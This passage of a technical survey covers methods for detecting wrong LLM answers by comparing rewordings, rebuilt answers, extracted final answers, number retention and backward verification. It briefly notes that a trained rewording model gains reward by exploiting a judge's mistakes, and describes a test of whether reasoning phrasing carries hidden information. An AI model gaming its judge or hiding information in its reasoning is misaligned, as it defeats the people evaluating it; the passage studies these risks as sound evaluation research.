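Qwen3-8B almost never changed the meaning of a question, largely because it stayed close to the original wording. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B varied its wording freely but changed the meaning of more than a third of the questions. Training corrected much of that, but about one rewording in eight still failed, so anyone using such a model would have to keep screening the rewordings.

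The screen can be wrong. Two other language models judged 83.7% and 85.8% of the rewordings acceptable, and human readers judged 83% acceptable on a sample of 100 questions. These figures are close to the first judge's 87.5%, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed about the same rewording. The training also gives the rewording model an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses that a rewording has changed the question, the answer is likely to be marked "wrong", which earns the rewording model a high reward.

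Yu and colleagues then tested eight answering models on questions each had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, one accepted rewording made Qwen2.5-3B wrong on 40% of them and GPT-5 on 10%. With five attempts, the shares rose to 87% and 26%. The rewordings that caused errors were about as long and grammatically complex as those that did not, so screening by length or sentence structure would not remove them.

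If these rewordings were used to check answers, every one of these flips would be a false alarm, because the first answer was right. A good source of second versions should change wrong answers more often than right ones. These experiments don't test whether the trained model does that, because they include no wrong first answers. Its rewordings are better suited to stress-testing a model than to checking its everyday output. The rule of giving no credit when the meaning changes is useful for both.

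They also trained Qwen3-8B to give the correct answer to these difficult rewordings. After training, the share of SimpleQuestions items for which it answered every accepted rewording correctly rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share for which it answered at least one correctly fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The share with a mixture of right and wrong answers therefore fell from about 32% to 19%, which should mean fewer false alarms. But the share with no right answer rose by about 3 percentage points. If some of those wrong answers also became more uniform, they would be harder to catch by checking for disagreement.

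### Rewriting part of the answer

A method can also keep part of the first answer and have the model write the rest. Lanham and colleagues did this to test whether a model's reasoning helps because of what it states or because its exact phrasing carries hidden information. They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the reworded part and gave a final answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, which suggests that exact phrasing mattered little.

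That experiment did not test error detection. Its result is an average, which could stay the same even if some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But the procedure avoids copying the final answer, as long as the kept part stops before the answer appears.

An error in the kept part of the reasoning can still affect the new answer, as another of their experiments shows. One problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers replaced a sentence of the reasoning with one that used 20% instead of 24%. The model continued and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose another wrong answer, 4.67%. A faithful rewording of an early mistake could have the same effect, and the second answer would then agree with the first.

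Matching answers can also be weak evidence about the reasoning. On three sets of science questions, removing some or all of the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On those questions, the model would probably have repeated its answer whatever the reworded steps contained. On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, so a new continuation is a more demanding test.

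*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam) avoids copying in a different way. It is for systems that look up documents and give them to the model along with the question. It splits an answer into single claims and writes several versions of each, some using synonyms and some stating the opposite. A language model then judges every version against the retrieved text, which should support the synonym versions and contradict the opposites.

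In one of the paper's examples, an answer calls ibuprofen safe throughout pregnancy, but the retrieved text rules it out in the third trimester. A synonym version, such as "ibuprofen poses no danger at any stage of pregnancy", contradicts the text and gets a penalty of 1. An opposite version, such as "ibuprofen is unsafe during part of pregnancy", agrees with the text and also gets 1. If the judge is unsure, the penalty is 0.5. A claim's score is the average of its penalties, and the whole answer gets the highest claim score, so accurate claims don't offset a wrong one.

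The opposites guard against a judge that accepts everything. Such a judge would give the synonym versions no penalty and the opposites the full penalty, so the average would be 0.5. With the synonym versions alone, the claim would have received a perfect score.

Sok and colleagues tested 26 configurations on 67 answers from a company chatbot, 31 of which contained hallucinations. Their best configurations had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.94 over five runs. That is probably optimistic, because they chose those configurations using the same 67 answers. The data are also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

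With two versions of each type, an answer containing five claims needs about 31 calls: one to split it, ten to write the versions and twenty to judge them. The method treats the retrieved text as true, so an answer that repeats an outdated document will pass. It is also less direct for calculations. The duck problem never states Janet's earnings, so the judge would have to redo the calculation to reject $20.

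A masked diffusion model can also produce the second version. Ruan and colleagues hide 90% of an answer's tokens and have the model rebuild them from the rest in 16 steps, compared with 1,024 steps for writing an answer.

The costs in the table are for the examples above and do not include the first answer.

| Second version | Held fixed | Free to change | Model calls | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
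| Same question again | The question's wording | The whole answer | 5 to 40 answers, plus any comparisons | An error that this wording produces every time |
| Reworded question | The question's meaning | Its wording and the whole answer | 31 with ten rewordings | An error that the model makes in any wording |
| Reworded start of the reasoning | The question and the meaning of the kept steps | The later steps and the answer | 2 or 3 for each starting point | An error in the kept steps |
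| Altered claims | The source text | The claims and the judgment on each | About 31 for five claims | An error in the source text |
| Masked and rebuilt answer | The question and about 10% of the answer | The hidden tokens | 4 rebuilds of 16 steps each | A wrong figure that stays visible or that the visible words suggest |

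## How are final answers extracted and compared?

Final answer match is a yes-or-no score for whether two versions of an output end in equivalent answers. Ruan and colleagues define it as

s_ans = 1 if E(x₀) ≡ E(x̂₀), and 0 otherwise,

where x₀ is the first output, x̂₀ is the second version, E is a program that extracts the final answer from a text, and ≡ means "is equivalent to". The program can extract the wrong piece of text, and the comparison can misjudge answers that the program extracted correctly. Either mistake can cause a false match, which hides a disagreement, or a false mismatch, which raises a false alarm.

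### Finding the answer in the text

BMC's extractor has three rules and moves to the next only when the one before finds nothing.

| Order | Numerical answer | Multiple-choice answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A number in an answer tag or after a set marker, such as "#### 42" | A letter in an answer tag or a box |
| 2 | A concluding sentence, such as "The final answer is 42" | A sentence such as "The answer is A" |
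| 3 | The last number in the text | A letter standing alone at the end |

The last-number rule is the riskiest. It extracts 9 from "Janet earns $18 a day by selling 9 eggs". It also extracts 9 from "Janet earns $20 a day by selling 9 eggs", so the two versions count as a match although their answers differ. It extracts 18 from "By selling 9 eggs, Janet earns $18 a day", so this version and the first count as a mismatch although both answers are right. Ruan and colleagues say they penalize this fallback when the text contains several unformatted numbers, but their formula allows only 0 or 1, so it can't include a penalty.

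*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests extraction rules on 120 wrong answers to maths problems. A checker that took the first number in the text accepted 100 of them. Requiring an explicit answer marker reduced that to 28, and a stricter rule for reading the number reduced it to zero. The test was designed to break checkers, so such errors should be rarer in ordinary output. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) reports that a manual check of its own extractions found no stray figures, even though some of its rules didn't require a marker.

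Extracting answers by their markers requires a rule for choosing among several marked answers, because a model may box one answer, then correct a mistake and box another. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the last boxed answer for this reason.

Sometimes the extractor finds no answer in a reply. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-based rules failed on 97.6% of EuroLLM-1.7B's replies to ARC-Challenge, but on almost none from the 9-billion-parameter version. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the failure rate was 8.1% on ARC-Challenge and 32.4% on GPQA. An extractor that works well for one model or set of questions may therefore often fail on another.

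A low extraction failure rate can also be misleading. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), which uses rules much like BMC's, reports that fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K outputs yielded no answer. But the last-number rule returns a number whenever the text contains one, even if that number isn't the answer.

A consistency check should treat a missing answer as a separate outcome. If the extraction program returns an empty string for both wordings, a simple comparison will count them as a match. If only one answer is missing, the comparison will report a disagreement without evidence of one. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records "extraction failure" separately from "wrong answer", though it counts both as incorrect when calculating accuracy.

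### Deciding whether two answers are equivalent

Checkers usually begin by normalizing the answers, which means removing differences that shouldn't matter. A checker can remove currency signs and spaces, turn number words into digits and read the result as a number, so that "18", "18.0", "$18" and "eighteen" are equal. For fractions and formulas, it can use algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions is zero, which shows that 0.25 equals 1/4 and that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3.

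Normalization can also remove differences that matter. If a checker drops units, "$18" matches "18 cents". If it drops percent signs, 25% matches 25, but if it converts percentages to decimals, 25% matches 0.25. Punctuation can be ambiguous too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) criticizes a widely available extractor for assuming that a full stop is always a decimal point. A German reader would read "1.500" as fifteen hundred.

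Some answers are equivalent only in the context of a particular question. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) give examples of equivalent answers that rule-based checkers can reject, including the pairs below. The last pair is shortened.

| One answer | Another answer | When they are equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Whenever the question allows either unit |
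| π/4 | 45° | When π/4 is an angle in radians |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | When the question allows rounding |
| k < −5 | (−∞, −5) | When the interval gives the possible values of k |
| (6,3), (9,3) | (9,3), (6,3) | When the order of the pairs doesn't matter |

In the last row, swapping the two pairs doesn't change the answer, but changing (6,3) to (3,6) does, and a checker that ignored all order would miss the difference.

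Allowing for rounding can create errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited a checker that accepted two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards, so 10,001 was accepted as a match for 10,000. That tolerance might suit a measured distance, but it would hide an error in a count of votes, so whole-number answers to counting problems should match exactly.

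### How often checkers make mistakes

Most studies of these checkers compare a model's answer with an answer key. A checker makes a false rejection when it marks a right answer wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer right.

Most errors made by rule-based checkers are rejections of correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three of these checkers on a reasoning model's answers to four sets of maths problems. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference, after confirming that it agreed closely with human judges. The checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the problem set, and at least 98.8% of the answers they accepted were correct. On a set of general science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, the same checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the correct answers.

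Many false rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and tested four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the forms each checker was meant to handle. One configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of that configuration's failures. These percentages depend on the mix of rewrites in the test, and models may add a full stop much less often than Xin did.

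The audit also separates rejecting an answer from failing to reach a verdict. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites and accepted all the rest. The cases without a verdict need a second checker, because counting them as disagreements would produce false alarms.

Xu and colleagues report that, of 226,000 answers a rule-based checker had marked wrong, 38.5% were right according to two language models. This figure can't be compared directly with the much lower false rejection rate, because it is a share of the rejected answers rather than of the right answers. For example, if a checker is given 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, it might reject 63 of the right ones and all the wrong ones. About 39% of its rejections would then be mistaken, but its false rejection rate would be only 7%.

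The alternative is to ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent. It can use the question to recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but it may also accept answers that differ. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite one comparison on 500 MATH problems:

| Checker | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% |
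| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Other model-based checkers do much better. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested one on 114 constructed MATH cases, including exact copies, different answers, blanks and numbers off by one. The checker's only mistake was to accept a blank. Those cases are easier than many real answers, so the checker may make more mistakes in practice.

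Answers with several parts are harder to compare. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets that were only partly correct. A checker that did this when comparing answers across rewordings might match "x = 2" with "x = 2 or x = 3" and miss the disagreement.

Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker by applying the rules first, then using a model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. On their hardest set of maths problems, the rules alone rejected 12.3% of correct answers. Adding a model trained to compare answers cut this to 2.4%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

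These error rates may not carry over to a comparison of two outputs from the same model. Such outputs often share a format, which should reduce false mismatches, but the extractor has to work on both. If it fails independently on 10% of texts, 19% of pairs will lack at least one answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares a model's answers with each other and tries several cleaned-up forms of each, counting a match if any pair of forms passes. This should prevent some false mismatches, but each extra comparison could also produce a false match.

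### Agreement by chance

Even a perfect checker will find some matches that are due to luck. If a model gives possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent attempts both give the first answer with probability p₁ × p₁, both give the second with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on. The chance that they agree is therefore

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

| How the model answers | Chance of a match |
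|---|---|
| Four options, each with probability 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four options, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 100 different numbers, each with probability 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first case, a match doesn't change the chance of being right, because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time whether or not a second guess agrees with it. In the second case, the effect of a match depends on whether the model's favourite answer is right. If it is, pairs of right answers account for 0.49 of the 0.52 chance of a match, so a match raises the chance of being right from 70% to about 94%. If the favourite is wrong, about 98% of matching pairs are wrong.

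The number of plausible wrong answers therefore affects how strongly a match suggests that the answer is correct. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on each of two questions. One is multiple choice, and the model spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. The other asks for a number, and the model spreads its errors evenly over 60 wrong values.

| | Four options | Numerical answer |
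|---|---|---|
| Both attempts are right | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Share of matches that are right | 57% | 96% |

The model is equally accurate on both questions, but a match is much stronger evidence on the second. Real numerical errors are less evenly spread, because some mistakes are easy to make. A model that leaves out the 4 eggs Janet bakes with will get $26, and it may well repeat the mistake.

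The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. The copy that BMC rebuilds is not independent, because the model is given about a tenth of the first answer's tokens, which can make a match more likely even when the answer is wrong.

On multiple-choice questions, a user can shuffle the options before the second attempt and compare the text of the chosen options instead of their letters. A model that always picks the second option would give matching answers every time without shuffling, but only about a quarter of the time with four options in random order. Comparing the text also helps when one answer is a letter and the other is the option written out, a difference that *General-Reasoner* (2025) identifies as a cause of false rejections. Shuffling doesn't help if the content of a particular wrong option leads the model to choose it.

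### What the final answer leaves out

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It might write "16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 8, and 8 × $2 = $18", which contains two errors that cancel out. If the second version also ends in $18, the final answers match and the comparison misses the errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether it is a mistake to accept such an answer depends on the checker's purpose. Someone who needs only Janet's earnings can use the $18, but a student copying the working would learn false arithmetic. Ruan and colleagues cite this limitation as a reason not to rely on the final answer alone.

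Some questions have more than one right answer. A model asked twice for a prime number between 10 and 20 could say 11 and then 13, and both would be correct despite the mismatch. Essays and summaries have no final answer to extract.

Computer programs don't end in a final answer either, so Ruan and colleagues compare their structure. They convert each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, and measure how much the trees overlap. They also measure how many tokens changed. Two correct programs that sort a list by different methods could look very different on both measures. Running both programs on the same lists would produce outputs to compare, at least for the lists tested.

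## How are the numbers in two versions compared?

Number retention compares all the figures in two texts, including those in the working. Ruan and colleagues define it as

s_num = |N(x₀) ∩ N(x̂₀)| / |N(x₀)|,

where N(x₀) is the collection of numbers in the first output and N(x̂₀) is the collection in the second version. Both collections keep repetitions, so a number that occurs three times in one text and twice in the other adds 2 to the overlap.

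Ruan and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An output with no numbers then scores 0, as if every number had changed. A user should record such cases as "not applicable".

Suppose the question is how many eggs Janet sells and the first output is "16 − 3 = 13. 13 − 4 = 9. Answer: 9". That output contains seven numbers: 16, 3, 13, 13, 4, 9 and 9.

| Second version | Numbers that reappear | Number retention | Same final answer? |
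|---|---|---|---|
| "16 − 3 = 13. 13 − 5 = 8. Answer: 8" | 16, 3, 13, 13 | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |
| "3 + 4 = 7. 16 − 7 = 9. Answer: 9" | 16, 3, 4, 9, 9 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Yes |

The version ending in 8 is wrong because it subtracts 5 eggs instead of 4. The version ending in 9 is right, but it adds 3 and 4 before subtracting, so it never produces 13 and loses two of the seven numbers. The two scores differ by one number. A shorter correct version, "3 + 4 = 7, which leaves 9", keeps only 3 of the 7 numbers (0.43) and ranks below the wrong version. Comparing final answers classifies all three versions correctly.

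Some numbers reappear only because the model can copy them from the question. Here, 16, 3 and 4 all come from the problem, so their reappearance is weak evidence about the calculation. But leaving them out still doesn't separate the wrong version from the correct one. Of the remaining numbers (13, 13, 9 and 9), the wrong version keeps both 13s and the correct one keeps both 9s, so each scores 2 out of 4.

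Number retention can still reveal a change that the final answer does not show. If one version says "16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 8, and 8 × $2 = $18" and a second corrects the working, both end in $18. But the second replaces both 8s with 9s, so retention is 7/9, or 0.78. This is only a weak warning sign, because the valid change of method above scored lower.

In Ruan and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, number retention alone had an AUROC of 0.796, close to the 0.819 for final answer match. The share of masked tokens that the model rebuilt exactly had an AUROC of only 0.640. Numbers are therefore much more useful than the surrounding words for detecting wrong answers, at least in school arithmetic.

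### Numbers that the second version adds

Number retention is a form of recall, because it measures how many of the numbers in the first output reappear in the second and ignores any new ones. Ruan and colleagues give the example of "16 − 7 = 9. Answer: 9", which the model rebuilds as "16 − 7 = 9. Also, 9 × 100 = 900. But the answer is 9." All four original numbers reappear, so retention is 1. The added calculation is correct but irrelevant, and retention would still be 1 if it were false, such as 9 × 100 = 800.

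Precision uses the same overlap but divides it by the count of numbers in the second version:

precision = |N(x₀) ∩ N(x̂₀)| / |N(x̂₀)|.

Four of the seven numbers in the rebuilt text match, so its precision is 0.57. Ruan and colleagues offer an optional penalty for each surplus number, but they don't say how large it is.

The penalty is meant to discourage invented calculations while permitting legitimate intermediate steps, but counting numbers doesn't distinguish the two. If the model had instead rebuilt the text as "3 + 4 = 7. 16 − 7 = 9. Answer: 9", it would have added a helpful step, and precision would again be 4/7.

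Recall is better for judging the first output, because a stray calculation in the second version isn't an error in the first. If the stray calculation appears only in the first output, recall falls from 1 to 4/7, as it should. Precision matters more when someone plans to use the second version.

### What counts as a number

The score also depends on which characters the checker treats as numbers. Ruan and colleagues' example of a changed calculation labels its steps, as in "Step 1: 16 − 3 = 13. Step 2: 13 − 4 = 9. Answer: 9". If the checker counts the labels, this output has nine numbers. The wrong version with the same labels then retains 6 of 9 (0.67) instead of 4 of 7, so it now ranks above the correct version by another route, which retains 5 of 9 (0.56) if it has no labels.

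Dates, list numbers and question numbers can have the same effect. A checker can remove "Step 1" with a simple rule, but it needs a different rule for each style of label.

Numbers written as words, changes of unit and rounding cause false alarms, as they do with final answers. Rounding can cause more mismatches here, because one rounded value early in the working can change every figure after it. Each mismatch lowers the score only partly, whereas a mismatch in the final answer reduces it to zero. But a long solution has many more numbers that could fail to match.

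### What each number describes

A list of numbers doesn't show what each number refers to. "Revenue rose from $40 million to $50 million" and "revenue fell from $50 million to $40 million" contain the same numbers, so retention is 1 although the meaning has reversed. "Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4" also scores 1 against "Janet eats 4 eggs and bakes with 3", and the final answer is the same in both versions.

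The same problem can occur within one answer. In a case that Ruan and colleagues describe, the question asks for the cost of a pair of contact lenses, but the model calculates a "cost per contact" of $2.00. This happens to equal the correct cost per pair, which is 180/90. BMC as a whole gave the answer a low score of 0.569, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to the word "contact" being unstable in a problem about pairs. Changing "contact" to "pair" in the rebuilt text would not lower number retention if the 2 were kept.

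A stricter check would compare each number together with its unit and what it describes, such as "9, eggs, sold" or "2, dollars, per egg". This would catch the swaps above, but it would require extracting those descriptions reliably and deciding whether "sold" and "left over to sell" mean the same thing.

### Invented figures in financial summaries

Numbers in prose are harder to check than numbers in arithmetic because many can't be tested against a calculation. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) compared summaries with their source texts instead of with second versions. They looked for figures and claims that the source did not support, so their test is closer to measuring precision than recall.

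They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and two copies that they trained further, one on 1,000 examples of financial writing and the other also on financial questions and calculation exercises. All three models summarized the same 240 texts, of which 80 were excerpts from the annual reports that US companies file and the rest were synthetic. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so a faithful summary of those wouldn't contain any either.

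Li and Liu sorted errors by how hard they are to detect. The table gives the share of summaries that their automatic detector flagged.

| What the detector looks for | Example | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: an invented amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 6% | 83% | 91% |
| Level 2: an invented amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 4% | 35% | 46% |
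| Level 3: an unsupported claim about a quantity, without a figure | "maintained stable debt levels" | 18% | 4% | 13% |

One source text gave the growth in a company's data center revenue as 142% and contained no amounts of money. The original model kept the 142%. The copy trained on financial writing gave growth of 13%, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million.

The trained models had memorized some of these figures. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries of unrelated texts by the model with the extra training. Two summaries by that model could easily share the figure, and number retention would then count it as stable. Comparing a summary with its source catches the error.

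At the third level, the detector makes the original model look the worst, although it is the most faithful. It flagged 33 of that model's 80 summaries of synthetic texts without absolute amounts. Li and Liu inspected a sample of the flagged cases and concluded that nearly all were faithful paraphrases and that the true error rate was close to zero. The detector searches for phrases about trends and states and clears a phrase only if its key word also appears in the source, so it can flag a summary for replacing "grew" with "increased". That doesn't fully explain the result, because Li and Liu's examples include wording that was already in the source, which the rule as they describe it should have cleared.

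People also found the third level difficult. Two annotators independently labelled summaries of 50 texts, and Li and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. κ was 0.88 at level 1, 0.66 at level 2 and 0.45 at level 3.

The level 2 detector missed 34 of the 73 summaries that both annotators had marked as containing an invented amount. Almost all the misses involved source texts without absolute amounts. Some may reflect a difference in definition, since the annotators often disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" was a separate level 2 error. The level 1 detector had probably caught many of the summaries that the level 2 detector missed.

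Li and Liu also warn that an invented value can match an unrelated number in the source. If a company's report mentions 40 stores, a summary with 40 invented lawsuits will pass a comparison of numbers. This will happen more often with longer sources.

### Small changes to dates and quantities

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports particularly high error rates for numbers and dates in model-written text. The researchers made "numerical deviation" one of three kinds of factual error in HaluCheck, a collection of about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. The other two are invented details and facts attached to the wrong person or place.

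Language models made the alterations, which range from obvious to subtle. In a subtle example about a popular song, 1941 became 1942, a run of 29 weeks became 28, and the record number 20-1637 became 20-1638. The model also moved a release from early to late 1945 and added a false citation. If a checker reads the record number as two numbers, four of the eight numbers in the altered passage match the original. Checking number retention would therefore flag the passage, but it would miss the change from "early" to "late" because the year stayed the same.

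Perplexity hardly distinguished the altered texts from the originals. Under Qwen3-8B-Base, the average was 12.14 for altered texts and 11.05 for originals in English, and 16.74 and 16.67 in Chinese.

Qiu and colleagues then asked 14 models whether each text contained an error. On the English texts about real people and things, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate at 85%, with "uncertain" counted as half right. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55%, little better than guessing. Finding the exact words that were wrong was harder, with F1 scores of 73% for Gemini and 24% for Llama.

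These scores combine all three kinds of error, so they don't show how well the models detect wrong numbers. The benchmark also doesn't test number retention, because its errors were inserted on request and a model asked to write the passage again might never have made them.

### Recovering a hidden number

An older method checks an answer against the numbers in the question. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, hid a number in the question, gave the model a proposed answer and asked it to work out the missing number. For the duck problem, the new question could be "Janet's ducks lay x eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. If she earns $18 a day, what is x?" Working backwards gives 18 ÷ 2 + 4 + 3 = 16, which matches the original number, while a proposed answer of $20 gives 17 and fails the check.

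Unlike comparing two attempts at the original question, this can reject a wrong answer that the model repeats. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69 and the question asks for the smallest. A model gave the wrong answer, 23, in 24 of 40 attempts and the correct answer, 21, in the other 16, so a majority vote would choose 23. The researchers then hid the 69 and asked the model to recover it ten times from each answer. It got 69 every time from 21 and 75 every time from 23.

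Their method combines both kinds of evidence:

P(a) ∝ √(P_F(a) × P_B(a)).

P_F(a) is the share of the original attempts that gave answer a, and P_B(a) is that answer's share of all the successful recoveries. The square root of their product is √(0.4 × 1), or 0.63, for 21 and almost zero for 23, so the method chooses 21.

The improvement is much smaller when voting already works well. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, Weng and colleagues' method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 65.1%, but adding it to voting raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%. An older model, code-davinci-001, gained less than 0.1 percentage points over ordinary reasoning. It solved only about 14% of the original problems, so it probably did poorly on the reversed ones too.

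Jiang and colleagues found that, for about 60% of the questions voting got wrong, at least one attempt had the correct answer. If backward checking only chooses among existing answers, those are the only questions it can fix. It can still flag a wrong answer when no attempt is correct, but these accuracy figures don't measure that.

Some numbers can't be recovered even from a correct answer. In Weng and colleagues' example, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question asks for her weekend earnings. The answer, $169, doesn't depend on her Friday hours. Both methods therefore hide each number in turn and count the successful recoveries. Jiang and colleagues make eight attempts per number, so the four numbers in the duck problem would require 32 calls for each proposed answer.

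Hiding several numbers also helps when the model misreads the problem the same way in both directions. Suppose it leaves out the 4 eggs used for baking and answers $26. If it leaves them out again when asked for the number of eggs laid, it calculates 26 ÷ 2 + 3 = 16, and the wrong answer passes. Hiding the 4 exposes the mistake, because $26 means 13 eggs sold, and 16 − 3 − 13 leaves 0 eggs for baking instead of 4.

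Later researchers have used hidden numbers to test and train models as well as to check answers. *CogMath* (2025) uses recovery of a hidden value as one measure of whether a model understands a problem, and has a judge confirm that the altered problem is solvable. *ReverseMath* (2026) also hides values to turn existing problems into new ones. It rejects a new problem if the hidden value has more than one possible answer or if the text gives it away. A checker needs both safeguards, because it could reject a correct answer if the question is ambiguous or accept a wrong one if the number is leaked. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) trains models to reason backwards and tests them on backward problems selected from GSM8K and two harder sets.

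*BiVerify* (2026) works backward, checking a proposed answer against all the relevant conditions in the question without having to hide a number. It also checks the solution forward and can call mathematical tools, so the model doesn't have to do all the arithmetic itself. However, the model still sees the original solution during the backward check, so a misreading of the problem in that solution could influence how the model interprets the conditions.

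## How are valid rewordings kept from being flagged?

A check has to compare meaning to accept valid rewordings without missing a change such as "sells" to "buys". It can measure the similarity of two sentence embeddings, test whether each text implies the other, or ask a language model whether the two texts mean the same thing.

### How word matching penalizes a rewording

In an example from Ruan and colleagues, the rebuilt answer has Janet "vend" the "leftover" eggs for $2 "apiece" instead of selling the remaining ones for $2 each. The facts are the same, but the researchers put the word-level match at only about 0.3. BMC's measure compares tokens position by position, so adding one word can also shift later words so that they count as changed.

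Longer answers are less likely to match exactly. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that checks based on wording give a perfect score only when the responses are worded identically.

Comparing characters instead of words allows for small changes in word form. Ruan and colleagues estimate that "calculate" and "calculation" would have a similarity score of about 0.83. But "The answer is 18 dollars" and "The answer is 81 dollars" would score about 0.93 because they differ in only two characters.

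### Comparing sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. BMC uses a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into 384 numbers. Semantic similarity is then the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as arrows in space:

s_sem = φ(x₀) · φ(x̂₀) / (‖φ(x₀)‖ × ‖φ(x̂₀)‖),

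where φ(x₀) is the embedding of the first output and φ(x̂₀) that of the second version. The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If embeddings had only two entries, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

This method needs the least computation of the three, since ten answers take only ten runs of a small model and some arithmetic. Ruan and colleagues give the two egg-selling sentences a similarity of about 0.93, so an embedding-based check would probably accept the rewording.

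Tolerating rewordings is not enough to detect errors well. On GSM8K, semantic similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.659, hardly better than the 0.640 for exact token matches. It was more useful when combined with the other measures. Removing it from the full BMC score lowered the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.850.

### Testing whether each text implies the other

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Janet sells 9 eggs at $2 each" entails "Janet sells eggs", but the reverse doesn't hold. An entailment model (also called a natural language inference or NLI model) takes two texts in order and labels the pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Two-way entailment runs the model in both directions and treats the texts as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

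Two-way entailment can be too strict. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives six answers to the question of which planet is third from the Sun. Three name Earth, two Saturn and one Mars, so there should be three groups, but the test produced five. It separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because the second answer doesn't explicitly rule out Earth. It also split up the Earth answers, one of which was "I think it could be Earth". That split is easier to defend if the user cares whether the model expressed doubt.

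*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which two accurate accounts of heating ice fail the test because they order the information differently. It proposes averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs of answers instead.

Entailment also takes more computation than embeddings because the model has to read the texts in pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 runs. Programs usually reduce the number of runs by comparing each new answer only with the groups found so far, which saves the most when the answers agree.

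### Asking a judging model

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) group answers by meaning in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They give a judging model the question, one answer and short labels for the groups found so far, and the judge picks a label or writes a new one. They tell the judge to include the number in the label of any numeric answer, so $18 and $81 should end up in different groups. They also tell it not to recompute the answer. A judge that corrected a wrong sum would hide the disagreement the check is meant to find.

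Grouping answers with a judge model takes one call per answer, but each call uses a much larger model than an embedding does. Matta and colleagues cite audits that found about 94% accuracy in grouping answers to short factual questions. Most errors came from wordy refusals that the judge failed to group together.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared all three approaches with groupings made by a person. The approaches scored about the same, and none was best on every measure. For short factual answers, it may therefore make more sense to choose among them by cost than by accuracy.

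### Semantic entropy

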